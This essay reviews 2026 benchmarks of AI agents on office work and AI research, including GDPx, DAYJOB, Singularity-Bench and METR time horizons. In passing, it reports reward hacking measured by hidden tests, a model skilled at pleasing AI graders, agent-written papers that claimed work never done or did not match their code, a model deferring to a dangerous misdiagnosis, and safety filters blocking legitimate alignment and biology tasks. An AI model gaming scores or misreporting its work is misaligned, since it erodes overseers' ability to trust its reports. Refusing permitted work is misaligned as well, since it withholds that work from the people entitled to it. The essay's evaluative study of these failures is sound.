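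The 3% on AA-Briefcase likewise reflects only one way to score those tasks. For its index of model intelligence, Artificial Analysis compares models in pairs on task success, analysis and presentation, and turns the results into an Elo rating, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This rating can separate two models that both fail nearly every task, but a manager can't use it to judge whether either can do the work.

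### Finding the facts and working out the task

A GDPval request tells the model most of what it needs to know. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 did worse when they removed such details, and most of the newer tests remove far more. Finley and colleagues counted the difference:

| | GDPval, public set | DAYJOB, healthcare | DAYJOB, finance (public tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of request | 337 words | 49 words | 81 words |
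| Average number of input files | 1.2 | 19.8 | 25.7 |

One DAYJOB request asks only for "a brief document for this case for the upcoming M&M". An experienced clinician knows that M&M means a morbidity and mortality meeting, where staff review cases that went badly, and knows what the document should contain. The model has to infer this from the files, many of which are irrelevant. For example, the records for one patient in a nursing facility include maintenance and fire-drill logs.

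Sometimes a request rests on a mistake. In another task, an urgent-care clinician wants a quick look at the lab results before sending home a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a facial paralysis. The chart mentions neck pain after moving heavy furniture and slightly slurred speech, which could mean a torn artery and a risk of stroke. GPT-5.6 Sol identified a possible vascular cause, but wrote in its reasoning "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary" and called the discharge reasonable. It had read the right page and had the relevant medical knowledge, but misjudged what a colleague would want. A Grok model with the same records recommended holding the patient for emergency evaluation.

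APEX-Agents requires the agent to search through files, but its tasks usually specify exactly what to produce. Vidgen and colleagues had teams of professionals act out 33 projects over five to ten days, with one person playing the client. The teams sent emails, did research and made spreadsheets and slides, leaving an average of 166 files per project. The agent is then asked, for example, to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from the share price in a particular valuation model and the earnings in a particular set of accounts.

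APEX-Agents tasks are short. Experts who hadn't written them did a fifth of them from scratch and took 1.37 hours on average. GDPval's public tasks take an average of 6.7 hours by their writers' estimates, so length can't be why models scored so much lower on APEX-Agents. More likely reasons are the all-pass rule and having to find the right numbers among 166 files.

AA-Briefcase goes further, with thousands of chat threads, emails, meeting transcripts and data exports from projects that last several weeks. The Decoder reports that weaker models overlook relevant files or deliver something unusable, while stronger models meet the obvious requirements but miss details they could only work out by combining several sources. No model scored above 50% on 31 of the 91 tasks, so missing one or two criteria doesn't fully explain the low scores on this benchmark either.

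It is hard to say how many points models lose by having to find the context themselves, because these benchmarks also differ from GDPval in their tasks and grading. GDPval's experiment with shortened requests is better evidence because it changed only the request, but the models still had few files to search. A better test would give a model each DAYJOB task twice, once as it is and once with a full brief and only the relevant files. If the score rose from 24% to 60%, the main obstacle would be finding out what the work is, and a firm could overcome much of it by writing better instructions.

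### Length and the choice of difficult tasks

Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), released in June, consists of deliberately long tasks. More than 250 experts contributed past projects that had taken them days or weeks. Moving a running cheetah from one video into another would qualify, because the editor has to track the animal, cut it out of every frame and match the colours, whereas applying a colour filter to a video would be too small a task. Most tasks require the agent to operate desktop software with a mouse and keyboard as well as write code.

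When Agents' Last Exam launched, the best combination of model and harness was GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. It passed fewer than half of the tasks in the easiest tier and under 10% in the hardest, though it scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The main combinations averaged below 1% on the hardest tier. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that agents complete about one in four tasks. A journalist could therefore truthfully report AI's score on this benchmark as 1%, 10% or 25%.

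According to PYMNTS, Sun told FrontierNews.ai that the team built the exam to check predictions that AI agents would surpass humans in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. Hard tasks are suitable for this because a few clear failures are enough to refute a claim that broad. They are much less suitable for estimating what share of office work AI can do today, because ordinary jobs contain many small tasks and tasks without a checkable result, and Sun and colleagues deliberately excluded both.

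Length is hard to separate from difficulty. DAYJOB's tasks would take a professional an estimated average of 13.6 hours in healthcare and 16.6 in finance, but Finley and colleagues don't report whether models do worse on the longer ones. The estimates may also be high, since the APEX tasks estimated to take 1.70 hours took experts 1.37. A long task gives a model more chances to make a mistake that makes the rest of the work wrong. Grok 4.6 made one that it could also have made in a twenty-minute task. It planned a furniture retailer's expansion using forecasts that added customers' returns to sales instead of subtracting them. With the signs corrected, the loan it recommended would have broken the company's agreement with its lenders.

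Some designers also use current models to make their tasks harder. Expert contributors to APEX-Agents could try a draft task on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and revise it after seeing the answers. Those three models then scored 18.3% or 18.4%, while two models not used in this way, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, scored 24.0% and 23.0%. Flash is smaller than Pro, yet it scored almost six points higher, possibly because the experts had tuned the tasks to the weaknesses of Pro and the other two. The pattern isn't conclusive, since GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 and Flash used about eight times as many tokens as Pro. Still, scores on such tasks partly reflect how hard the experts tried to beat those three models.

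### Harnesses and safety filters

In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including finance, law, biology and chip design. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) gives the top score at launch as 12%, for Claude Opus 5.5. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November the top score had risen to 19.3%, for GPT-6.2 Astra.

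Kan and colleagues wanted hard tasks, but they warn that safety filters also lowered the scores of some models. These filters block requests they classify as dangerous, and they sometimes interrupted work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended). A model may therefore have failed a biology task because it couldn't do the work or because the developer's filter blocked it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology in the launch results, and Kan and colleagues think this is probably because its filters were weaker.

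Filters can lower an average considerably. If 11 fields count equally, a model that scores 22% in eight of them and zero in the other three because of filters averages 16%. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without the three affected fields and say that either ranking could be considered correct. The filtered score is more useful to a laboratory deciding which model to buy, since its staff will run into the same filters. Results from the model without filters are more useful to a government that wants to know what the model could do for an attacker. Filters explain little about low scores in law and finance, where dangerous requests are presumably rare.

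Results also depend on the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, with a standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). Scores on office tasks may depend on the harness much less. On JobBench, switching GPT-5.4 to a different harness changed its score by about six points.

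Finley and colleagues ran every model in the same harness, with a terminal, a file editor, a task list and no web search. This makes the ranking fairer, but the scores may underestimate how well a developer's own product would perform in an office. The harness could plausibly explain why a model scores 24% instead of 30%, but probably not why it scores 3% on one test and 74% on another.

### Finance, law and AI research in one benchmark

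The fields in GDPx include finance, law and "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps build better AI. Its scores by field might therefore show directly whether AI is further along in ordinary work or in AI research.

At launch, GPT-6 Astra led clearly in recursive self-improvement, while Kan and colleagues wrote that "basically every model scores exactly 0" in finance and law. For a few reasons, this difference is not evidence that AI is better at AI research than at office work.

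Grading is the most important reason the scores differ. Kan and colleagues grade finance and legal tasks all-or-nothing by default, but in their second ranking they give partial credit on both to get more information from the tasks. Under the default rule, a model could score zero by getting nothing right or by missing a single point on every task. Unless the self-improvement tasks are graded as strictly, a higher score on them doesn't show better work.

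Different companies also wrote the tasks for different fields. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* site lists 14 partners, including Extrapolate for recursive self-improvement, Living Context for finance and Chakra for law. Kan and colleagues say the aim was to have tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time. How far a field's score falls below 20% depends on how well its supplier judged the difficulty, which has little to do with how advanced AI is in that field. Each field also has only 19 tasks on average, so a couple of unusually hard ones can noticeably lower its score.

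The suppliers also have commercial interests, because they sell data and simulated workplaces that AI developers use to train their agents. A supplier gains if models seem to still need a lot of training in its field. It might also have sold similar tasks to one developer but not another, which would give the first developer's model an advantage. The tasks could still be good, and such companies may be among the few with the experts to write them. The same concern applies to DAYJOB, because Surge AI made the benchmark and also sells training data.

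Changes in scores over time would be easier to compare across fields than the scores themselves, because each field's tasks, suppliers and rules would stay the same. But grading is all-or-nothing and the finance and law scores are zero, so models could improve a great deal in those fields before any of them completes a whole task and the score rises. Progress in self-improvement would then seem faster even if it wasn't. Partial credit in every field would help, and so would scores from human professionals.

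### How useful a low-scoring model can be

A model that passes 24% of DAYJOB's tasks isn't ready to do that kind of work unsupervised. A firm that sent out the model's work unread would regularly send out mistakes, some as large as the $25.7 million error in the fund's reports. The strict rule is appropriate for judging whether a model can work unsupervised, and the low scores are strong evidence that today's agents can't replace an experienced analyst.

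Low scores are weak evidence against using the model as an assistant. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 at a DAYJOB healthcare task costs $7.10 on average, while a professional needs more than 13 hours to do the task. Even if only a quarter of attempts are completely right, each success costs under $30. The main expense is the time spent finding out which attempts are right and fixing the others. The model may save a professional most of two working days if she can check a draft in an hour, but it saves her almost no time if she has to redo the analysis to check it.

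APEX-Agents shows how much a model's usefulness depends on whether the user can check its answers. GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of tasks on an average attempt, but passed 40.0% at least once in eight attempts. A user who can recognise a correct answer could benefit from the higher figure, but one who can't would need a model that is right every time, and no model passed more than 13.4% of tasks on all eight attempts.

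Scores also depend heavily on the model. Finley and colleagues tested 30 model configurations, and the median one passed 0.6% of healthcare attempts, so a clinic that uses a mid-ranking model to save money shouldn't expect results anywhere near the headline score.

Even the ranking can mislead a buyer. GPT-6.2 Astra leads GDPx, but Kan and colleagues themselves call OpenAI's newest models extremely unpleasant to work with. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi reports mostly negative user feedback and says the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which is a reason to be careful with any benchmark that relies on AI judges. An office with mostly routine work might reasonably prefer a lower-ranked model that follows instructions better.

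## How benchmarks of research tasks are built

Much of AI research ends in a number, such as how fast a program runs or how often a model answers correctly, whereas someone has to judge an office memo. In most benchmarks of AI research, an agent has to improve such a number. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 tests and demonstrations of AI doing AI research. In 12 of them, a program or an AI judge scores the work against a target that the designers set. The other three rely on human reviewers.

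Chan and colleagues divide research into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Existing tests mostly cover the coding in the second stage and running small experiments in the third. For the first stage, they mention one experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on a benchmark, sometimes more accurately than experts, but choosing between two ideas is easier than coming up with a good one. Chan and colleagues also find little data on whether AI can manage a large training run, which means spreading the work over many machines and stepping in when something goes wrong.

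### RE-Bench and the effect of more time

RE-Bench, which METR released in November 2024, consists of seven problems in machine-learning engineering. The work includes writing kernels, small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a graphics processor (GPU). Each problem has a time limit and is scored automatically. Human experts worked on the same problems so that METR could compare them with AI agents.

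Whether AI or the experts scored higher depended on the time limit. *Technical Performance*, a review by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that the best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the AI when both had 32 hours. An agent can write and test a first version within minutes, while a person may need much of the first hour to read the code, but the people were evidently better at finding further improvements.

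These figures are for 2024 models. Today's best agents can do 12-hour engineering tasks and produce systems as good as those of human teams, at least on one recent benchmark. But they still seem to have trouble using all the time available. Kirgis and colleagues point to PostTrainBench, which gives agents a fixed time to improve a small language model. Its testers had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

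MLE-bench and PaperBench, two other early tests, take their tasks from work that people have already done. MLE-bench uses 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. Designers can therefore compare an agent's score with human scores on the leaderboard. In PaperBench, the agent must reproduce a published machine-learning paper from scratch, and a judge checks the attempt against a detailed list of criteria.

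Some high scores on PaperBench come from an easier version, PaperBench Code-Dev, on which Alibaba's Qwen team reports 93.0% for its model Qwen3.8-Max. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that this version only assesses whether the agent wrote the right code, not whether the code runs or produces the paper's results. AI has improved at full reproduction too. Anthropic describes a benchmark on which AI systems reproduced published results about 20% of the time in 2024 and which they saturated fifteen months later. But an agent reproducing a paper is given the idea and most of the experimental design.

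### Why machine-scored targets suit AI

Anthropic also tests how much its models can speed up code that trains an AI model. It reports speed-ups of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. The task has no maximum score, so it doesn't saturate the way an exam does. This is one reason Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends optimisation problems to benchmark designers. But the size of a speed-up depends on how slow the original code was, and faster training code doesn't speed up research by the same factor. If training takes a fifth of a project's time, even instant training would shorten the project by only a fifth.

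Automatic scores let an agent make progress by trial and error. It changes the code, runs it and keeps the change if the score goes up. Most of its ideas can be bad as long as each one is quick to test. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Weco AI, a company that develops research agents, in which one agent rewrote another's code for eight days. Only seven of its 99 rewrites beat the best version so far, but together they raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's own engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. With the same failure rate, a person who needed a week to test each idea would make slow progress.

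An agent may also raise its score without achieving what the designers wanted, which is known as reward hacking. To limit this, Srikanth and colleagues graded every rewrite on data that the agent being revised never saw. They also measured reward hacking on a separate set of kernel tasks by comparing the score visible to the agent with a hidden one. The rate was 55% for the original agent, 32% after the rewrites and 39% for the engineers' agent. A benchmark without hidden tests would have counted these false gains.

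Developers can also train models on these tasks, because an automatic score can serve as the reward for each attempt. AI therefore probably improves fastest at the kinds of research task that are easiest to benchmark, so rising scores may overstate its progress in research as a whole.

### Larger tasks in the benchmarks of 2026

When one attempt takes hours or days, an agent has to choose which ideas to test. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) measured how much better choices help, using AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning problems from published papers, in areas such as mathematics, bioinformatics and forecasting. The agent gets a problem, a dataset and a metric, but no starting code. It has 24 hours on a single GPU to devise a method, build it and submit predictions for data whose answers it can't see.

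The 20 problems use different metrics, so AIRS-Bench converts each result to a common scale. The worst result of any agent counts as 0 and the best published result as 1. The formula is

score = (φ(s) − φ(worst)) / (φ(best published) − φ(worst)), where φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − perfect result|

Suppose the worst agent is right 50% of the time, the best published method 95% and a new agent 90%. On a linear scale from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the published method, the new agent would score 0.89. AIRS-Bench gives it only 0.70, because it makes twice as many errors as the published method. This seems fair, since the last few percentage points are usually the hardest. The drawback is that scores depend on which other agents took part. If the worst agent had been right only 20% of the time, the new agent would get 0.75.

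Foster and colleagues' agent averaged 0.684 with a fairly small open model. Having it write 15 possible changes at each step and pick the most promising one to run raised the average to 0.711. Letting it do small pilot experiments before picking raised the average to 0.729. If the agent could have tried all 15 without using extra resources and kept the best, it would have reached 0.748, so pilot experiments and judgement together achieved about 70% of the possible improvement. This is one of the few measurements of how well AI chooses ideas, but the agent chose only between variations on a solution to a problem that someone else picked.

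*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests much more engineering. It has agents build six systems of the kind AI developers depend on, starting from very basic code and without internet access. It then compares each one with a system human engineers built, running on the same hardware.

| Task | Time allowed | Human-built system for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Train a language model from scratch | 12 hours | OLMo 2 training recipe |
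| Prepare a model to gain more from later training | 12 hours | PRISM data mixture |
| Train a coding agent by reinforcement learning | 12 hours | Miles |
| Serve a large model to many users' coding agents | 12 hours | SGLang |
| Build a harness for a coding agent | 6 hours | Claude Code |
| Run 28 models on a shared cluster | 4 hours | Dynamo |

Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, matched or beat the human-built system on all six tasks. Its overall score was 1.25, while the other ten agents averaged 0.60. Zhou and colleagues write that it "may have the skills needed to reach the singularity", meaning the point where AI can take full charge of its own development.

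This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. SGLang, for example, is a general tool that has to serve many models, while the agent had 12 hours to write a server for one model and one kind of traffic. Specialised software often beats general software on the job it was made for. The designers also chose all six goals and how to measure them, so the agents never had to decide what was worth building. The engineering result is still striking, because large communities of engineers developed these tools and an agent matched them in half a day from a minimal start.

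Researchers more often ask an AI for help with one step of a project that is already under way. Lin and colleagues built ARE-bench from recordings of such requests, including requests to repair a failed run or restructure a paper. The agent gets a summary of the researcher's earlier requests that still apply, ten on average. It also gets the project's files as they were at the time, including outdated drafts and failed attempts. It passes only if its work meets every item on a checklist, which averages about 16 items.

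GPT-6.1 Sol passed 66.2% of the 75 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.9%, while the other five models stayed below 40%. Much of the difficulty came from requirements that followed from the project's earlier decisions and existing files. Three of the weaker models passed about 69% of tasks when the judge ignored these requirements, but only 28% to 40% when it included them. In one task, two agents both got a training run working again, but one of them had changed parts of the method that the researcher's reference paper required, so its run no longer tested what it was supposed to test. Agents fail in similar ways on office benchmarks that make them search through a company's files, so this weakness isn't specific to research.

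On ARE-bench, designing and running experiments were among the three hardest of the seven stages for every model, and preparing data was the easiest. The models' rankings also changed from stage to stage. Kimi K3 came third in coding and last in writing, so a benchmark of code alone would give a poor idea of how useful it is to a researcher.

### Two papers that the experts rejected

Some developers have tested AI on whole research projects by submitting papers it wrote to conferences. One of three papers by an agent called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues consider such successes weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the accepted ones. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter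 of the decisions.

Kirgis and colleagues tried a different method, which they call shadow evaluation. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made them public. They gave an AI agent each paper's central question and asked one or more of that paper's authors to review the agent's work. The first question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The second was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The answers weren't online, so the agent couldn't look them up or remember them. The reviewers had also spent months on the same problem.

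The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness. For each question it had six days, $3,000 for its own model use, GPU credits and full access to the web. It could delegate work to copies of itself and send drafts to several AI reviewers. People stepped in to fix a bug in the harness, extend the original deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

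The reviewers rejected both papers anyway. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the one on personas 2 out of 6, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the other 1 out of 6, the lowest possible score. They thought the agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the reviewers' own early ones. But the agents gave up on these hypotheses too soon, after testing them on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper claiming that no such detector could work. Nguyen called this "a huge leap", since the failure of a few methods doesn't show that every method fails.

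More feedback would probably not have helped, because the AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never went back to try a different approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Both papers were over the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

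To check whether the harness was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent made better use of real data but had the opposite problem with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. It also ended with a negative result based on experiments that were too small.

Two papers are too few to show how often AI agents would succeed at such projects. If agents could write an acceptable paper on half of such questions, both papers would still be rejected a quarter of the time. There is also no human score for comparison, and conferences reject plenty of papers by people. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence.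 The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Stronger models have also come out since the test.

The details of the failure are more informative than the two scores. The papers weren't borderline cases, and the reviewers' objections are specific enough for other experts to check. The agents had money and time left, working experiments and accurate criticism, but still didn't change their approach. A lack of engineering skill would not easily explain this. How much it matters for AI progress depends on how often that progress requires a change of approach. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading developers is open-ended and how much consists of improving well-defined metrics.

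### Mathematics and the natural sciences

Mathematics shows how quickly a very hard benchmark can saturate if a program can check the answers. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI had corrected many of the problems by then, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain a rise this large. The people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, though, so solving one doesn't produce new knowledge. Epoch AI also has a collection called FrontierMath: Open Problems, which mathematicians have tried and failed to solve but for which a program can check a proposed solution, though such problems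 are hard to find.

A program can't check the answers to most open questions in science. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and to list the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. One proposal is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. Nine AI agents each wrote one paper on each of the 15 proposals, with no time limit, and none of the 135 papers met every condition.

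That zero is partly due to strict grading. In 128 cases, the agent hadn't supplied adequate files or records, such as training logs or a plan written before the experiments, so the paper would have failed however good the science was. Only 83 papers missed the scientific targets. If meeting 90% of the scientist's success conditions were enough, GPT-6 Astra would have passed on four of its 15 papers.

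The honesty failures are more serious. Lee and colleagues found that 114 papers broke at least one integrity rule. In 90, the paper didn't match the code, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never completed. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of 15 papers passing, but it was also the judge, which may have helped it. All 15 papers by Claude Opus 4.8 failed. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misreporting in papers from the same model, but they were looking for attempts to deceive, while Lee and colleagues also counted careless mismatches. Kirgis and colleagues had also told their main agent to double-check its subagents' work, and it caught five false or invented results before they reached a paper. Better supervision may therefore make agents more trustworthy, but a laboratory that relied on their reports without checking them would be taking a serious risk.

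### Small experiments, leaked answers and closed laboratories

Public benchmarks are limited to small experiments. An AIRS-Bench task allows 24 hours on one GPU, and the training tasks in *Singularity-Bench* allow 12 hours on four. Leading developers train their models on thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. Methods that work well in a small experiment sometimes stop helping at that scale. Finding out which ones will still work is an important part of a researcher's job, and these benchmarks don't show whether an agent can do it.

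Leaked solutions are a risk wherever tasks come from public sources. Chan and colleagues note that code from GitHub, Kaggle competitions and published papers can end up in a model's training data, which would make the model look better at research than it is. Cutting off the internet, as Zhou and colleagues did, stops an agent from looking things up but doesn't remove what it has already learned. SGLang's source code is public, so Opus 5.5 may have learned some of its techniques in training. Unpublished questions avoid this problem only until the paper comes out. One of the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues used is already public, so they will need new papers to test future models fairly.

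Outsiders also can't test everything the laboratories have. Anthropic deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't use the company's strongest model. Public tests leave out the private code, unpublished findings and large experiments that a laboratory's own agents work with. For these reasons, public scores may underestimate how well agents perform inside a laboratory.

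Nearly all of these benchmarks also have the agent work alone, but an agent that fails to write a publishable paper by itself might still save its user weeks of work. In a laboratory, a researcher could have told the personas agent after five hours that its dataset was too small, and left the engineering to the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing people, AI and mixed teams on the same research tasks, but such studies are expensive because they need skilled researchers as participants.

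## Putting both kinds of task on one scale

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and RE-Bench score models differently, so their results don't show whether AI is further along in ordinary work or in research. Two methods could put such results on one scale. METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Epoch AI works out how hard a benchmark is from how well different models do on it, without using human times.

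### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed experts on the tasks in RE-Bench, on those in a larger collection called HCAST, and on 66 short new tasks, and ran AI agents on the same tasks. They estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An agent that completes a two-hour task usually does it several times faster than the person.

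Each agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to the human time. In a slightly rearranged form, the formula that METR (2026) uses is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two changes the odds of success as much as going from four hours to eight.

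On METR's original suite of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Putting p = 0.8 and t = 27 into the formula gives a β of about 0.585, which means that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The rest of the curve follows:

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
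| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The seven-second figure comes from extending the curve far beyond what the data can support. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), estimates that measuring a real 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% faulty. He also warns against reading the 50% horizon as the length of task that people can hand over to AI, because some work is only worth automating if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

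The 63% for a two-hour task is an average over tasks that vary a lot. METR looked at how GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, did on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which tasks suit the model can therefore do much better than the average.

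### How precise the estimates are

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the estimate became 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The same revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, mainly because the tasks had changed. Because estimates rose for recent models and fell for older ones, growth after 2023 looked faster, with a doubling time of 131 days instead of 165.

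Human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Where it has no successful timed attempt, researchers estimate the length, as they did for 26 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the timings for relying on a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

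Such errors affect individual horizons more than the trend. If every human time were overestimated by a factor of two, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would distort the trend, though, and METR can't rule this out while most of its long tasks have no measured times.

The shape of the curve can make a model's estimated horizon fall when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and occasionally failed tasks that take a person only a few minutes. When METR changed all of the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. The 50% horizon fell because the curve no longer flattened to account for failures on easy tasks.

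Equal multiples of task length may not be equal increases in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's chart probably exaggerates the progress between GPT-4, at under four minutes, and the models of early 2025. The same effect doesn't explain the later growth, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later.

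### Time horizons for other kinds of work

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses self-contained tasks that a program can grade, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The measure therefore covers the software skills that ordinary work and AI research share, plus some small-scale AI research, but very little other office work.

It leaves out much of AI research too. In _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), Epoch AI says that such benchmarks include fine-tuning a small model but not coordinating five projects at once without a clear criterion for success. It drew up its own list of over sixty AI research tasks so that people can see which parts of the job a rising score covers.

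In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks, some from other fields. Horizons for competitive programming, mathematics contests and science questions ranged from about 50 to over 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through websites and applications, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

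Computer use is the closest of these to office work. If its horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter and doubles every four months, it is five to seven doublings behind, or about two years. AI could therefore seem very poor at ordinary work while improving at it as fast as at research. Epoch AI described systems that completed a little over 40% of the tasks in OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark whose tasks typically take people less than two minutes each. Poor tools may explain some of this gap, since the OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

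METR had little evidence for other fields. For some benchmarks it had only each model's overall score, so it had to assume how steeply success falls with task length. It also had almost no evidence on the main skills of managers or nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

A time horizon also makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. METR found that questions about longer videos were barely harder than questions about shorter ones. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, although expensive jobs presumably take longer. If office tasks follow the same pattern, a plain success rate would be more informative than a horizon.

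More recent data from inside AI companies suggest that horizons are much shorter in real research than on METR's tasks. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that between March and October 2026 its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to these figures gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon would have doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's tasks.

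The same calculation gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, so the agents barely became more reliable on short tasks. These numbers are very rough because they come from only two ranges of task length and because researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as they improved.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and Google's at about nine. He calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. A good part of this gap may come from how human time is measured. METR's contractors start a task without knowing the project, whereas an expert who works on it every day might finish as much as ten times faster. Naam argues that a more than 30-fold gap is far too large for this to explain, and attributes much of it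 to the messiness of real work. This is plausible, since METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

### Why the measure reached its ceiling in 2026

A set of tasks can't measure a 40-hour horizon if almost all of them take people less than a day. METR estimated that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, but The Decoder points out that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

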